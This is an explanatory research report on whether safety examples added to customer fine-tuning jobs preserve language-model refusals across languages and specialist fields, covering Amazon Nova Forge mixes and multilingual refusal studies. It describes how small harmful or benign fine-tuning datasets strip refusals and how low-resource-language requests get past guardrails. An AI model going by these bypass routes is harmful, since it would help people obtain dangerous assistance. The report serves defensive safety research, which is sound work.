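# Do English and general-purpose safety examples protect fine-tuned language models in other languages and specialist fields?

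## How safety examples are added to a customer's fine-tuning job

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Amazon train one on an enormous collection of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse requests for help with serious harm. Many of their customers want a model for a narrower purpose, such as sorting a firm's contracts, answering a clinic's patients in Portuguese, or suggesting molecules for a chemist to test. They get it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset for that purpose. The result is a customer fine-tune, and the customer often makes it through the developer's own online service.

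Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals that the developer built into a model, even when the customer's data contain nothing harmful. A common remedy is to add safety examples to the training data, each pairing a harmful or sensitive request with a safe answer. Most such examples are in English, and most concern general harms such as violence, drugs, hate speech and malware. Do English safety examples keep a fine-tuned model from answering harmful requests in other languages? And do general-purpose examples protect a model in a specialist field such as medicine or chemistry, where a harmful request may look much like an ordinary one?

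### What fine-tuning changes

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It produces one token, then repeats the computation. It refuses a harmful request when the opening tokens of something like "I can't help with that" are more probable than the opening tokens of an answer. Because refusal depends on these probabilities and not on a rule written in code, any training that shifts them can also change whether the model refuses.

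Supervised fine-tuning needs pairs of a prompt and the answer the customer wants. The training software measures how improbable the model finds the wanted answers, a quantity called the loss, and changes the weights to bring it down:

L_task(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log π_θ(y_i | x_i), summed over i = 1 to N

Here θ is the model's weights, N is the number of prompt-answer pairs, x_i is the i-th prompt and y_i is its target answer. The term π_θ(y_i | x_i) is the probability the model assigns to y_i given x_i. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the answer's loss, and a token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11.

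The software can change all the model's weights, or it can leave them unchanged and train a small set of added weights (an adapter), a method called LoRA. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers both for its Nova models, and its *Supervised Fine-Tuning* recommends the adapter to customers with very little data. Either way, the formula contains only the customer's N pairs, so it doesn't reward the model for keeping behavior that those pairs leave out, including refusals. Engineers call a severe loss of earlier behavior catastrophic forgetting.

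### How developers train refusals, and how ordinary data can weaken them

A developer can train refusals with the same supervised method, using harmful requests as prompts and safe answers as targets. It can also use preference training, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. The usual method in the studies that follow is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. Its loss for one prompt x, with better answer y⁺ and worse answer y⁻, is

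L_DPO(θ) = −log σ( β · [ log(π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] )

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting that governs how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. In words, the loss falls as the model comes to favor the better answer over the worse one by a wider margin than the copy did. For a refusal, y⁺ is the safe answer and y⁻ the harmful one.

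Commercial services also filter what goes into a model and what comes out. Amazon uses such filters with its model Nova 2 Lite, which it trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training against a score that stands in for people's judgments), according to AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025). Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not the filters, so a service can block a harmful answer that the model would give after fine-tuning.

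In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that a customer could undo a model's refusal training for very little money. They summarize the work in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, led it to answer a broad range of harmful requests, including types that the examples did not cover. Meta's Llama-2-Chat also began answering harmful requests. Qi and colleagues concluded that the training had removed a general restraint, since it could hardly have taught the model so many new skills. They then fine-tuned on popular datasets with no harmful content, which researchers use to make models more capable, and refusals still weakened, though less. Both models are now old, but this last finding shaped most of the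 research on safety examples, because it meant that a customer with no bad intent could end up with a less safe model.

It did not explain why harmless data should do this. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposed an explanation in October 2026, based on how the model would have responded to each training prompt before fine-tuning. If it would have answered anyway, training it on an ordinary answer requires no change in when it refuses. But models also refuse some harmless questions, often because the wording resembles something harmful. Training on helpful answers to these questions pushes the model from refusing to answering, and the habit of answering can carry over to harmful requests that aren't in the data.

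Researchers tested this idea by fine-tuning three small models, with 3, 4 and 8 billion weights. A separate judge model then scored their replies to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). On one standard set of requests, the average score was between 1.00 and 1.13 after training on ordinary data, between 2.08 and 2.82 after training on harmless data that the models had been more likely to refuse, and above 4.5 after training on openly harmful data.

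The effect occurred only when the model initially refused a large share of the harmless prompts and those prompts had no superficial cue that let it fit the data without changing its refusals more generally. Wang and colleagues compared two training sets that the 8-billion-weight model initially refused at nearly the same rate, 94% and 91%. The model answered 5% of harmful test requests after training on the set with such a cue and 69% after training on the set without one. (They counted any reply that lacked a refusal phrase as an answer.) After training on another set, which had no cue but an initial refusal rate of only 33%, it answered 11%. Each result comes from a single training run, so only the large differences are informative.

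This is in slight tension with the 2023 result, in which popular datasets did noticeable damage. The models, datasets and training settings all differ, but together the results suggest that ordinary data can weaken refusals by anything from almost nothing to a great deal, depending on which kinds of requests the model is trained to stop refusing. This matters most for specialist customers, such as a poison-control line or a chemistry supplier, which could well hold thousands of legitimate questions that a cautious model would refuse. However, Wang and colleagues built their data deliberately, so their results do not show how often a real customer's records would meet both conditions.

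Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model refused ordinary instructions about as rarely after fine-tuning as before (3.5% against 3.0%), so a customer who checked only everyday prompts would have noticed no change in its refusals. Diluting the data did not reliably help. When they added up to 2,000 dialogue summaries or school mathematics problems to 1,000 of their examples, the harm score fell in every case, in some only slightly, but the share of harmful requests without a refusal stayed at 79% or more in all but one mixture. Safety examples can be expected to help more because they contain refusals, which these additions did not.

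### A mixed job, step by step

A fine-tuning job starts with the customer's own data. For Nova models, AWS suggests thousands to tens of thousands of demonstrations per task and prioritizes quality and variety over volume. The customer or the developer then adds safety examples from the developer's stock, from a public collection, or from people who write them for the purpose. Sometimes these are matched examples, which resemble the customer's data in task, format or subject. The safe answer can be a refusal or, for a question about medication doses, careful general information and a suggestion to ask a pharmacist.

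Next comes the mixing share, the part of the training data that consists of safety examples. Suppose a clinic has 9,000 question-and-answer pairs and adds 1,000 safety examples. The share is

p = 1,000 / (9,000 + 1,000) = 10%

The software shuffles the pool and works through it in batches. A batch of 32 pairs then holds about three safety examples on average, so nearly every change to the weights reflects some pressure to keep refusing. In symbols, the model now trains on a combined loss:

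L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · L_safety(θ)

L_safety(θ) = −(1/M) · Σ log π_θ(s_j | h_j), summed over j = 1 to M

L_task is the loss on the customer's pairs, as before. M is the number of safety examples, h_j is the j-th harmful or sensitive request, and s_j is its safe answer. λ is the weight of the safety term relative to the task term. Shuffling all the examples into one pool automatically sets λ to p/(1 − p), where p is the share of safety examples in the pool. For the clinic, λ is 1/9, or about 0.11. An engineer who has only a few safety examples can instead set λ higher by hand, so that each one counts for more.

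That conversion holds if every example counts equally. Some training software averages the loss over tokens instead, which gives short examples less weight, and refusals tend to be short. If the clinic's answers are 360 tokens long and its safe answers are 40, the safety examples make up 10% of the pool but only about 1.2% of the tokens in the loss. Two studies that both report "10% safety data" may therefore have given that data quite different weight in training.

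L_safety covers only the languages and subjects in its examples. If all 1,000 are English requests about general harms, the loss contains no term for a harmful request in Portuguese, or for one that a nurse might phrase as a question about drug interactions. Any protection against such requests has to come from generalization. The weight changes that make refusal more likely after the training requests may also make it more likely after these, but how far they do has to be measured by experiment because it can't be worked out from the formula.

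The last step is to test the fine-tuned model. Task prompts show whether it does its job. Harmful requests are used to measure the harmful-answer rate, the share of those requests that the model answers. Papers also call this attack success, compliance or violation rate, and they count it in different ways. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones reveal excess refusal, the usual result of adding too many safety examples. A customer who runs the same tests on the model before fine-tuning can tell what the job changed. An English test set measures safety only in English, so a model that passes it can still fail in the language its users write.

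This section is about safety examples added during the customer's job, not the safety training that a developer does before release. Researchers often blur the two. Many studies train a model on safety examples in one language and immediately test it in others, without using any customer data. These studies show whether refusals initially spread from one language to another, but not whether they would survive later fine-tuning on, say, insurance claims, or whether including English safety examples in that fine-tuning would preserve them across languages. The results are therefore evidence about the developer's safety training, but only indirect evidence about the customer's job.

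### Amazon Nova Forge

Amazon sells a service that mixes data this way and documents the settings. It released the service in December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Nova Forge*, 2025) and still offers it a year later. In AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, the company invites customers to blend their own data with Amazon's at several stages of training. Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug company building a drug-discovery assistant on Nova 2 Lite, is one of the customers it presents.

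The customer specifies the mix of training data in a settings file. One line gives the percentage that comes from the customer. The lines below it divide the rest, which Amazon supplies, among named categories whose percentages must add up to 100%. One category is "rai", for responsible AI. Nova 2 has a second, "reasoning-rai", and both concern safety and fairness. AWS gives four sample mixes, and multiplying its figures gives the last column below.

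| Sample mix | Customer data | Responsible-AI share of Amazon's part | Responsible-AI share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 1, text | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Nova 2, text | 50% | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| Nova 1, multimodal (text, images, video) | 50% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Nova 2, multimodal (text, images, video) | 50% | no separate category | not stated |

These shares are small. AWS's sample settings for a Nova 2 run call for 100 training steps with 32 examples in each, or 3,200 in all. At 0.75%, about 24 of them would come from the responsible-AI categories, roughly one in every four batches. Even so few may do some good, since ten examples were enough to do harm in 2023. AWS states in its launch post, *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*, that mixing helps preserve "safety benefits" along with other skills, but it publishes no measurement of the effect.

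Customers can change all of these numbers, and can set a category to 0%. A newer guide, AWS's *Nova Data Mixing*, calls 50–70% customer data a good default for most uses. At 70%, with the Nova 2 proportions from the table, the responsible-AI share would drop to 0.45%. The guide's list of categories does not include "rai", though it ends in "etc." The accompanying notebook shows four mixes made up only of code, mathematics, chat and reasoning, and a customer who copied any of them would add no examples from a safety category. The newer guide also restricts mixing to a different type of computing service from the one in the older guide, so the available categories may differ.

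The version of the model a job starts from matters as much as the data mix. AWS divides Nova's development into four stages, with safety training in the fourth. It advises customers who care only about their own task to fine-tune the finished model without mixing in Amazon's data. These customers inherit the developer's refusals but add no safety examples to protect them. AWS advises customers who also want good general performance to mix in its data but start from a version that has not yet had the fourth stage. The safety examples then have to teach the model to refuse without any earlier safety training to build on. The settings also let customers add safety examples to a finished model, which is the setup most research assumes and the one used in the sample file for Nova 1.

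AWS describes the safety examples in its "rai" category in a single line, as cases and scenarios about "ethical AI principles, safety considerations, and responsible technology deployment", without naming any languages or subjects. Amazon's other documents give related details but do not specify what the category contains. Amazon wrote safety demonstrations in multiple languages for the first Nova models, but it does not link them to the "rai" category that customers can mix in. AWS's *Responsible use* lists the content that guided the development of those models, such as self-harm, controlled substances, violence, malware and insults. These are general harms, and AWS does not link them to the category either. The main text of the Nova 2 technical report describes multilingual red teaming, in which testers or programs try to provoke harmful answers, and checks for help with chemical and biological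 weapons, but these tests do not show what the training data contained. AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* covers only broad kinds of data, such as licensed, synthetic and public text.

An outside assessment offers some support for this. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin gave Amazon's public summary of the training data for Nova 2 Lite a C+ for transparency, partly because its descriptions of the data were too general (AIAL, *Nova 2 Lite*, 2026). The summary covers the model's training data as a whole, so the low grade is only weak evidence about the safety examples.

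Amazon is more specific about where its protections are meant to work. Nova 2 Lite supports over 200 languages, but AWS has optimized it for only 15: Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Simplified Chinese, Spanish and Turkish. Bengali, Indonesian and Swahili are not on the list. AWS says the model's guardrails "are intended for use in optimized languages only". Amazon also did not design the model to give specialized advice in domains such as medicine, law or finance. AWS wrote these limits for the standard model and cautions that not all of them apply to versions that customers have adapted. Customers are responsible for testing those versions and adding suitable guardrails.

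## Refusals by language, before and after fine-tuning

A customer who adapts a model for speakers of Portuguese or Swahili starts with the refusals that the developer's training produced in that language. In 2023, these refusals could be weaker than those in English. Yong and colleagues found that harmful requests in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models, could get past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) reports that Deng and colleagues also found harmful answers more likely in such languages. GPT-4 is now several generations old. Newer models still refuse unevenly across languages, but English is no longer reliably the safest.

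### Before any customer data

The most detailed recent comparison is *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* by Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026). They tested models from five families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek) on 315 harmful requests in ten languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese. They varied how randomly each model picked its words, which gave 61 combinations of model and setting, and ran every request ten times on each. Another model graded the 1.9 million answers. On a sample of 300, it agreed with human graders at least 93% of the time about whether an answer was safe.

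Harmful-answer rates ("jailbreak success rates" in the paper) ranged from 2.3% for the safest Claude combination to 28.1% for the least safe Grok one. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected from the 2023 work. Grok did worst in English, at 22.0% compared with 12.3% in Bengali. Of the 61 combinations, 22 gave harmful answers most often in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude.

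Only 2.2% of the Grok family's answers showed incomprehension, and correcting for them left English 6 to 9 percentage points worse than every low-resource language, so a failure to understand the Bengali requests probably does not explain Grok's results. On a second test set, 22 of 53 combinations again did worst in English, but eight GPT combinations had replaced eight Grok ones. Which models look worse in English therefore depends partly on the requests.

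An average rate also mixes several causes. The model may refuse unreliably, the language may be hard for it, or one request may have changed its meaning in translation. Zhang and colleagues separated these with item response theory, a method from the scoring of exams, in which each model is a test-taker and each request a question:

P(safe) = σ( α_i · [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] )

The first inner bracket is model j's reliability at refusing, made up of its overall reliability θ_j and an adjustment δ_jL for language L. The second is the difficulty of request i, made up of its difficulty in English (β_i), the effect of the language as a whole (γ_L), and any effect specific to that request in that language (τ_iL). α_i sets how sharply the request separates reliable models from unreliable ones, and σ is the same squeezing function as in the DPO loss.

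After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, 44% of the requests were harder to refuse in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. A language can therefore look as safe as English on average while models still fail to refuse some requests in it, most often about theft, property crime or weapons. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more between runs, so a customer who tries each request only once will get a less reliable figure in Swahili than in English.

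Translation errors explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but they produced some of the extreme cases. Native speakers found noticeable faults in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali requests. One translation changed hot-wiring a car to warming a car.

Studies of low-resource languages still mostly find the 2023 pattern. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten models in 78 such languages. On average, 21.9% to 44.4% of requests that a model answered safely in English got an unsafe answer after translation, though translation errors affect which languages look worst. This measure leaves out requests that got an unsafe answer in English, so it would miss a model like Grok that does worse in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused harmful requests less often in languages with fewer resources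 but still answered harmless ones, which is evidence against general confusion as the cause.

The gap between languages depends heavily on the model and the grader. Among the open models in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), average harmful-answer rates in low-resource languages ranged from about 1% to 37%. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that when AI safety institutes jointly tested two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, safeguards were only slightly weaker outside English. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports mostly lower refusal rates in ten African languages than for the same requests in English. But a second automatic grader counted more refusals in the African languages than the first had, perhaps because it could process longer answers without cutting them off.

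Anthropic published results by language for three models in its April 2026 system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to between 97.5% and 98.1% of harmful requests in each of seven languages: English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Hindi. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest in English, at 98.37%, and highest in Arabic, at 99.71%. It also refused more harmless requests in Arabic (1.09%) than in English (0.39%). Both rates were also higher in Hindi than in English. So Opus 4.6 seems to have been somewhat quicker to refuse outside English, which doesn't mean it was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

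All seven languages are widely used, and none is low-resource. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, combines the same seven languages in its headline result on harmful requests. The model gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) and 99.53% on Anthropic's chat site, which has one. If the seven languages count equally, a seven-point fall in one would lower the combined result by only one point.

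Excess refusal can vary by language too. On the 400 medical questions per language in *HealMed* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o refused none in English, six (1.5%) in Swahili and eight (2.0%) in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, so the problem has nearly disappeared for this kind of question.

Even among well-resourced languages, a model with high overall safety scores can be much less safe in one language than in another on a particular subject. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) introduced M-ALERT, a test with about 15,000 requests in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, sorted into 32 categories. It reports results for about 40 models, all old by now. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B both scored above 95% overall in all five languages. But Llama-3-8B gave safe answers to every English request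 about tax crime and to only 67.7% of the Italian ones, and Llama-3.1-8B's answers about propaganda were safe 55% of the time in English and 96.5% in German.

Friedrich and colleagues also counted how often a model's five answers to the same request, one in each language, were either all safe or all unsafe. For QwQ-32B this was 89%, although the model scored 97–98% in each language. Some of the mismatch is due to chance, since the models generated text partly at random. Still, a customer whose users ask about taxes in Italian would learn little from an overall score for Italian.

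### One thousand ordinary examples in nine languages

All of these tests used models as their developers released them. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, measured how refusals change when a customer then fine-tunes a model on ordinary data in one of nine languages. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 prompt-answer pairs in English, checked by hand that none touched on harmful subjects, and used the same model to translate the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. The nine training sets therefore had the same content, apart from translation errors.

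The researchers fine-tuned six small open models: Google's Gemma-3 with 1 and 4 billion weights, Meta's Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained LoRA adapters for one or three passes through the data and repeated every run with three random seeds, which produced 6 × 9 × 3 × 2 = 324 fine-tuned models. Another 27 with different settings and the six originals bring the total to 357.

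The main test was SORRY-Bench, a public set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. Each fine-tuned model received the requests in English and in the language of its training data. Native speakers had checked every translated request and rewritten the faulty ones. The judge model worked in English, so the researchers translated the non-English answers into English before grading them. They reported the compliance rate, which is the share of answers judged harmful.

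The table gives results for the smallest model in each family after one pass through the data, averaged over the three seeds.

| Model | Training language | Harmful-answer rate in English, before → after | Harmful-answer rate in the training language, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | same test |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
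| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | same test |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | same test |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Gemma-3-1B deteriorated the most. Its harmful-answer rate in English more than doubled after training on harmless English data, and training on the Hindi version of the same data weakened its English refusals even more. Testing this model only in English would at least have revealed a problem.

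When the larger Gemma-3-4B was fine-tuned on non-English data, its harmful-answer rate rose sharply in the training language. After training on Portuguese data, the model answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. An English test would not have revealed this, because English training data hardly changed the model's English refusals, and data in other languages generally made it refuse more harmful requests in English.

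In other cases, refusals increased. Qwen3-0.6B answered fewer harmful requests after training in every language except Chinese, but it also answered fewer harmless ones, which Hawkins and colleagues take as a sign that the model was breaking down. A lower harmful-answer rate is therefore an improvement only if the model still answers harmless requests. After training on Hindi data, Llama-3.2-1B answered more harmful requests in English but fewer in Hindi. The 3-billion-parameter Llama answered more harmful requests in English whatever the training language, but it answered more in the training language itself only when that language was English, Hindi, Portuguese or Spanish.

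Hawkins and colleagues conclude that training in other languages usually amplifies the effect seen with English training. In two-thirds of cases, the harmful-answer rate in the training language rose by a larger factor than in the all-English comparison. However, most other languages started from a lower rate than English, so a larger factor can mean a smaller absolute rise. Gemma-3-1B's rate in Hindi grew 2.5-fold, against 2.2-fold in the all-English comparison, but it rose by fewer percentage points (25 against 35) and the final rate was lower. For Portuguese, the rise was larger than for English by both measures.

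The results also depend on how strongly the LoRA adapter is scaled. LoRA multiplies the adapter's output by a fixed factor before adding it to the model's own. Hawkins and colleagues used a factor of 8 in their main runs, so that a small dataset would have a clear effect, and repeated some runs with a factor of 2. With a factor of 2, Gemma-3-1B's harmful-answer rate in English rose from 30.2% to 44.1% after English data, 36.8% after Portuguese and 44.8% after Hindi. Refusals still weakened, but Portuguese data now weakened them less than English data did, whereas it had weakened them more with a factor of 8. Llama-3.2-1B's harmful-answer rate in Hindi fell with a factor of 8 but rose slightly with a factor of 2. These results can't support a general ranking of training languages by risk.

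They also fit poorly with Wang and colleagues' explanation, in which ordinary data weaken refusals mainly when the model would have refused many of the training prompts. Hawkins and colleagues' prompts were bland, and Gemma-3-1B would presumably have answered nearly all of them, yet its harmful-answer rate doubled. The strong adapter setting and the model's small size may account for part of this. The test set may also contribute, since the model already answered 30% of the requests in it before fine-tuning.

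A general change in ability doesn't seem to explain the damage. Hawkins and colleagues gave every model a short test of general knowledge and found no consistent relation between changes in the score and changes in the rate of harmful answers. That rate rose in some models whose knowledge score rose and in others whose score fell. A customer therefore can't infer from good task performance that refusals have survived.

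Irish was the only language whose training data did not drastically raise Gemma-3-1B's harmful-answer rate, possibly because the data was badly translated. Native speakers checked a tenth of each translated training set and judged 17% of the Irish examples inaccurate and another 26% only partly accurate. No other language had more than 2% inaccurate. The translation of answers back into English was also weaker for Irish and Tagalog (74% accurate in a sample, compared with at least 91% for the other languages), so the grades in those two languages are less certain.

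In Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, refusals in the training language weakened more when that language was well resourced, roughly the reverse of what the 2023 work would suggest. Data quality could explain much of this correlation, since there were only nine languages and the least-resourced one had the worst translations. The correlation was not statistically significant in the other four models.

### Drift inside the models

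To look for a cause, Hawkins and colleagues examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it reads. At layer ℓ they averaged the hidden states for 44 harmful requests and subtracted the average for 44 harmless ones:

v_ℓ = mean h_ℓ(harmful) − mean h_ℓ(harmless)

The result is a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests inside the model. Its change during fine-tuning is the drift:

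Δv_ℓ = v_ℓ(after) − v_ℓ(before)

They took this measurement about four-fifths of the way through each network and reduced it to two dimensions so they could compare how far each model had moved.

In five of the six models, English data caused the largest drift, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to their original harmful-answer rate. Among the Llama versions, those that drifted least had the largest increases in harmful answers. Versions of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B that drifted slightly refused more often than the originals, while those that drifted further were closer to the original rate. The smallest Gemma and Qwen models showed no consistent relation between drift and harmful answers.

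Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small shift inside a model leaves it uncertain about a request, and that each model family then reverts to its own default, which is to answer in one family and to refuse in the other. This hypothesis is drawn from nine training languages per model. It is also based only on English requests, so it does not explain why Gemma-3-4B became so much less safe in Portuguese. A firmer conclusion is that the amount of change inside a model poorly predicts the change in its refusals.

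The study is also limited by the size of its models, most of which are far smaller than those offered by commercial fine-tuning services. A brief check on models with 8 and 14 billion weights, using English and Hindi data and the gentler setting, gave similarly mixed results. Harmful-answer rates fell in the Qwen models but rose in English tests of Llama-3.1-8B. That Llama model lost more of its English refusals after fine-tuning on English data than on Hindi data, while the 1-billion-weight Llama model showed the opposite pattern. The researchers tested each fine-tuned model only in English and its training language, so the study doesn't show, for example, how Hindi data would affect refusals in Portuguese.

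The researchers measured the damage that ordinary data can do, but they tested no remedy. The main limit for this report is that they added no safety examples, so their results don't show whether a hundred English refusals in the training mix would have prevented the fourfold rise in Portuguese.

### Why protection may not spread as easily as damage

Openly harmful training data affect languages more uniformly. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* that such data in one language weakened refusals in every language they tested, which they attribute to weights that the languages share. This may suggest, but does not establish, that English safety examples would protect refusals in other languages, such as Hindi.

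English safety examples may also help in other languages, because they change weights that all the languages share. But for a model to refuse a harmful request in Hindi, it has to detect that the request is harmful, and this has to make a refusal more probable than an answer. Training can make a model less safe in every language by breaking one step that they all share. Strengthening that step helps much less in a language where a different step is weak. Researchers have probed models' internal representations to find out which step fails.

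Harmful training data only have to weaken a model's existing tendency to refuse, as Qi and colleagues concluded from their 2023 experiments. But if the model's refusals in a language were already weak before fine-tuning, safety examples have to teach it refusal behavior that it never fully learned.

A customer's data mix could also teach the model to refuse only in English. Suppose the clinic from the earlier example trains on 9,000 Portuguese answers and 1,000 English safety examples. The model could lower its loss on both by refusing harmful requests in English and answering everything in Portuguese, because no example in the mix penalizes this. The language of a request could then act as a cue that limits the protection, much as a superficial cue limited the damage in Wang and colleagues' experiments. None of the studies above tested this. A test would need English safety examples and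 ordinary data in another language for training, and harmful requests in both languages for evaluation.

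## English-only and multilingual safety examples compared

A limited search in December 2026 found no public study that adds English safety examples to an ordinary fine-tuning job in another language and then tests the model's refusals in that language. Some studies compare English with multilingual safety data in training runs that include no customer data. Others include customer data but measure something else or use a different remedy. In most of these experiments, English examples also help in other languages, but how much they help varies greatly with the model and the training method. Some of the best results come from a model that often stopped replying in the user's language.

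### Four language mixes

For *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani built RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages. They class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. "Low-resource" is relative here, since all six are official EU languages and have far more written material than most of the world's languages.

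Each training example contains a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer, which is the form DPO needs. Language models wrote the requests directly in each language, covering 14 kinds of harm from fraud to weapons. There are 2,889 training examples and 1,400 test requests per language.

The researchers started from two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion weights, whose refusals other people had already removed. The experiment therefore tests whether English examples can rebuild refusals in other languages. This may be harder than preserving them in a customer's model, which normally keeps most of its refusals. The training data contained no ordinary examples.

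The table shows average harmful-answer rates ("attack success rates" in the paper) after training on each mix.

| Training mix | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
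| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |

English safety examples alone removed most of the harmful answers. In low-resource languages, the 70B model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.69% to 9.06%, although the training data contained nothing in those languages. With examples in all twelve languages, the rate fell to 0.77%.

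The 9.06% average combines very different rates across languages. After English-only training, the 70B model answered 0.05% of harmful requests in English, 2.12% in Polish, 13.54% in Slovak and 19.80% in Slovenian. Meta's released 70B model, with its refusals intact, answered fewer than 3% in Slovak and fewer than 10% in Slovenian. A developer who tested the retrained model only in English would have seen it refuse almost every harmful request and missed that it was less safe than Meta's version in seven of the other eleven languages, though only slightly in some of them.

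For the 8B model, the rate in low-resource languages was instead lower after English-only training (3.29%) than after training on all twelve languages (5.98%). Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the all-language mix gave the lowest rates for both models, but in their figures it gave the 8B model the highest average of the four mixes. On RTP-LX, one of two further test sets that measure toxic language, the 8B model's average rate was 0.99% after English-only training and 2.23% after training on all twelve languages. On the other, the two rates were practically equal.

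The all-language run also had twelve times as many examples as the English-only run and, because each run made three passes over its data, about twelve times as many weight updates. Its better result for the 70B model could come from the additional languages, the additional training or both.

The mix of six high-resource languages helps separate the effect of language from the effect of the amount of data. It had six times as much data as the English-only mix, and it lowered the 70B model's rate in low-resource languages by 43%, from 9.06% to 5.18%. Adding the six low-resource languages only doubled the data, but it lowered the rate by another 85%. For this model, having examples in the tested languages therefore seems to help more than the added data alone would explain. A run with 2,889 examples spread over all twelve languages would have tested this more cleanly, but the researchers did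 not include one.

After training on the mix without English, the 70B model answered 8.25% of harmful Polish requests, four times the rate after English-only training, even though the mix contained 2,889 Polish examples. English examples may improve safety in Polish in a way that examples in the other languages don't, or the difference may be due to chance. Krasnodębska and colleagues report no repeated runs, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

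Every preferred answer in the training data is a refusal, so a model could score 0% by refusing everything. The researchers tested the models' general knowledge, which hardly changed, but they report no test with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### The same amount of data in one language

The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with 2,889 examples in each case. Because the number of examples is the same, these runs show whether it is better to train on English or on the language of the test.

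| Test language | Harmful-answer rate after English data | Harmful-answer rate after data in the test language | Replies in the test language after English data | Replies in the test language after data in that language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.67% | 1.21% | 44.6% | 17.0% |
| Italian | 2.86% | 4.71% | 84.1% | 99.8% |
| French | 4.29% | 1.14% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| Spanish | 0.43% | 0.79% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
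| Portuguese | 0.36% | 4.86% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Polish | 2.04% | 3.43% | 75.9% | 76.9% |
| Czech | 2.41% | 1.24% | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Slovak | 3.63% | 5.00% | 23.4% | 48.1% |
| Slovenian | 2.09% | 1.57% | 43.7% | 74.6% |
| Lithuanian | 3.41% | 4.96% | 57.6% | 57.1% |
| Latvian | 6.16% | 8.07% | 53.2% | 51.7% |

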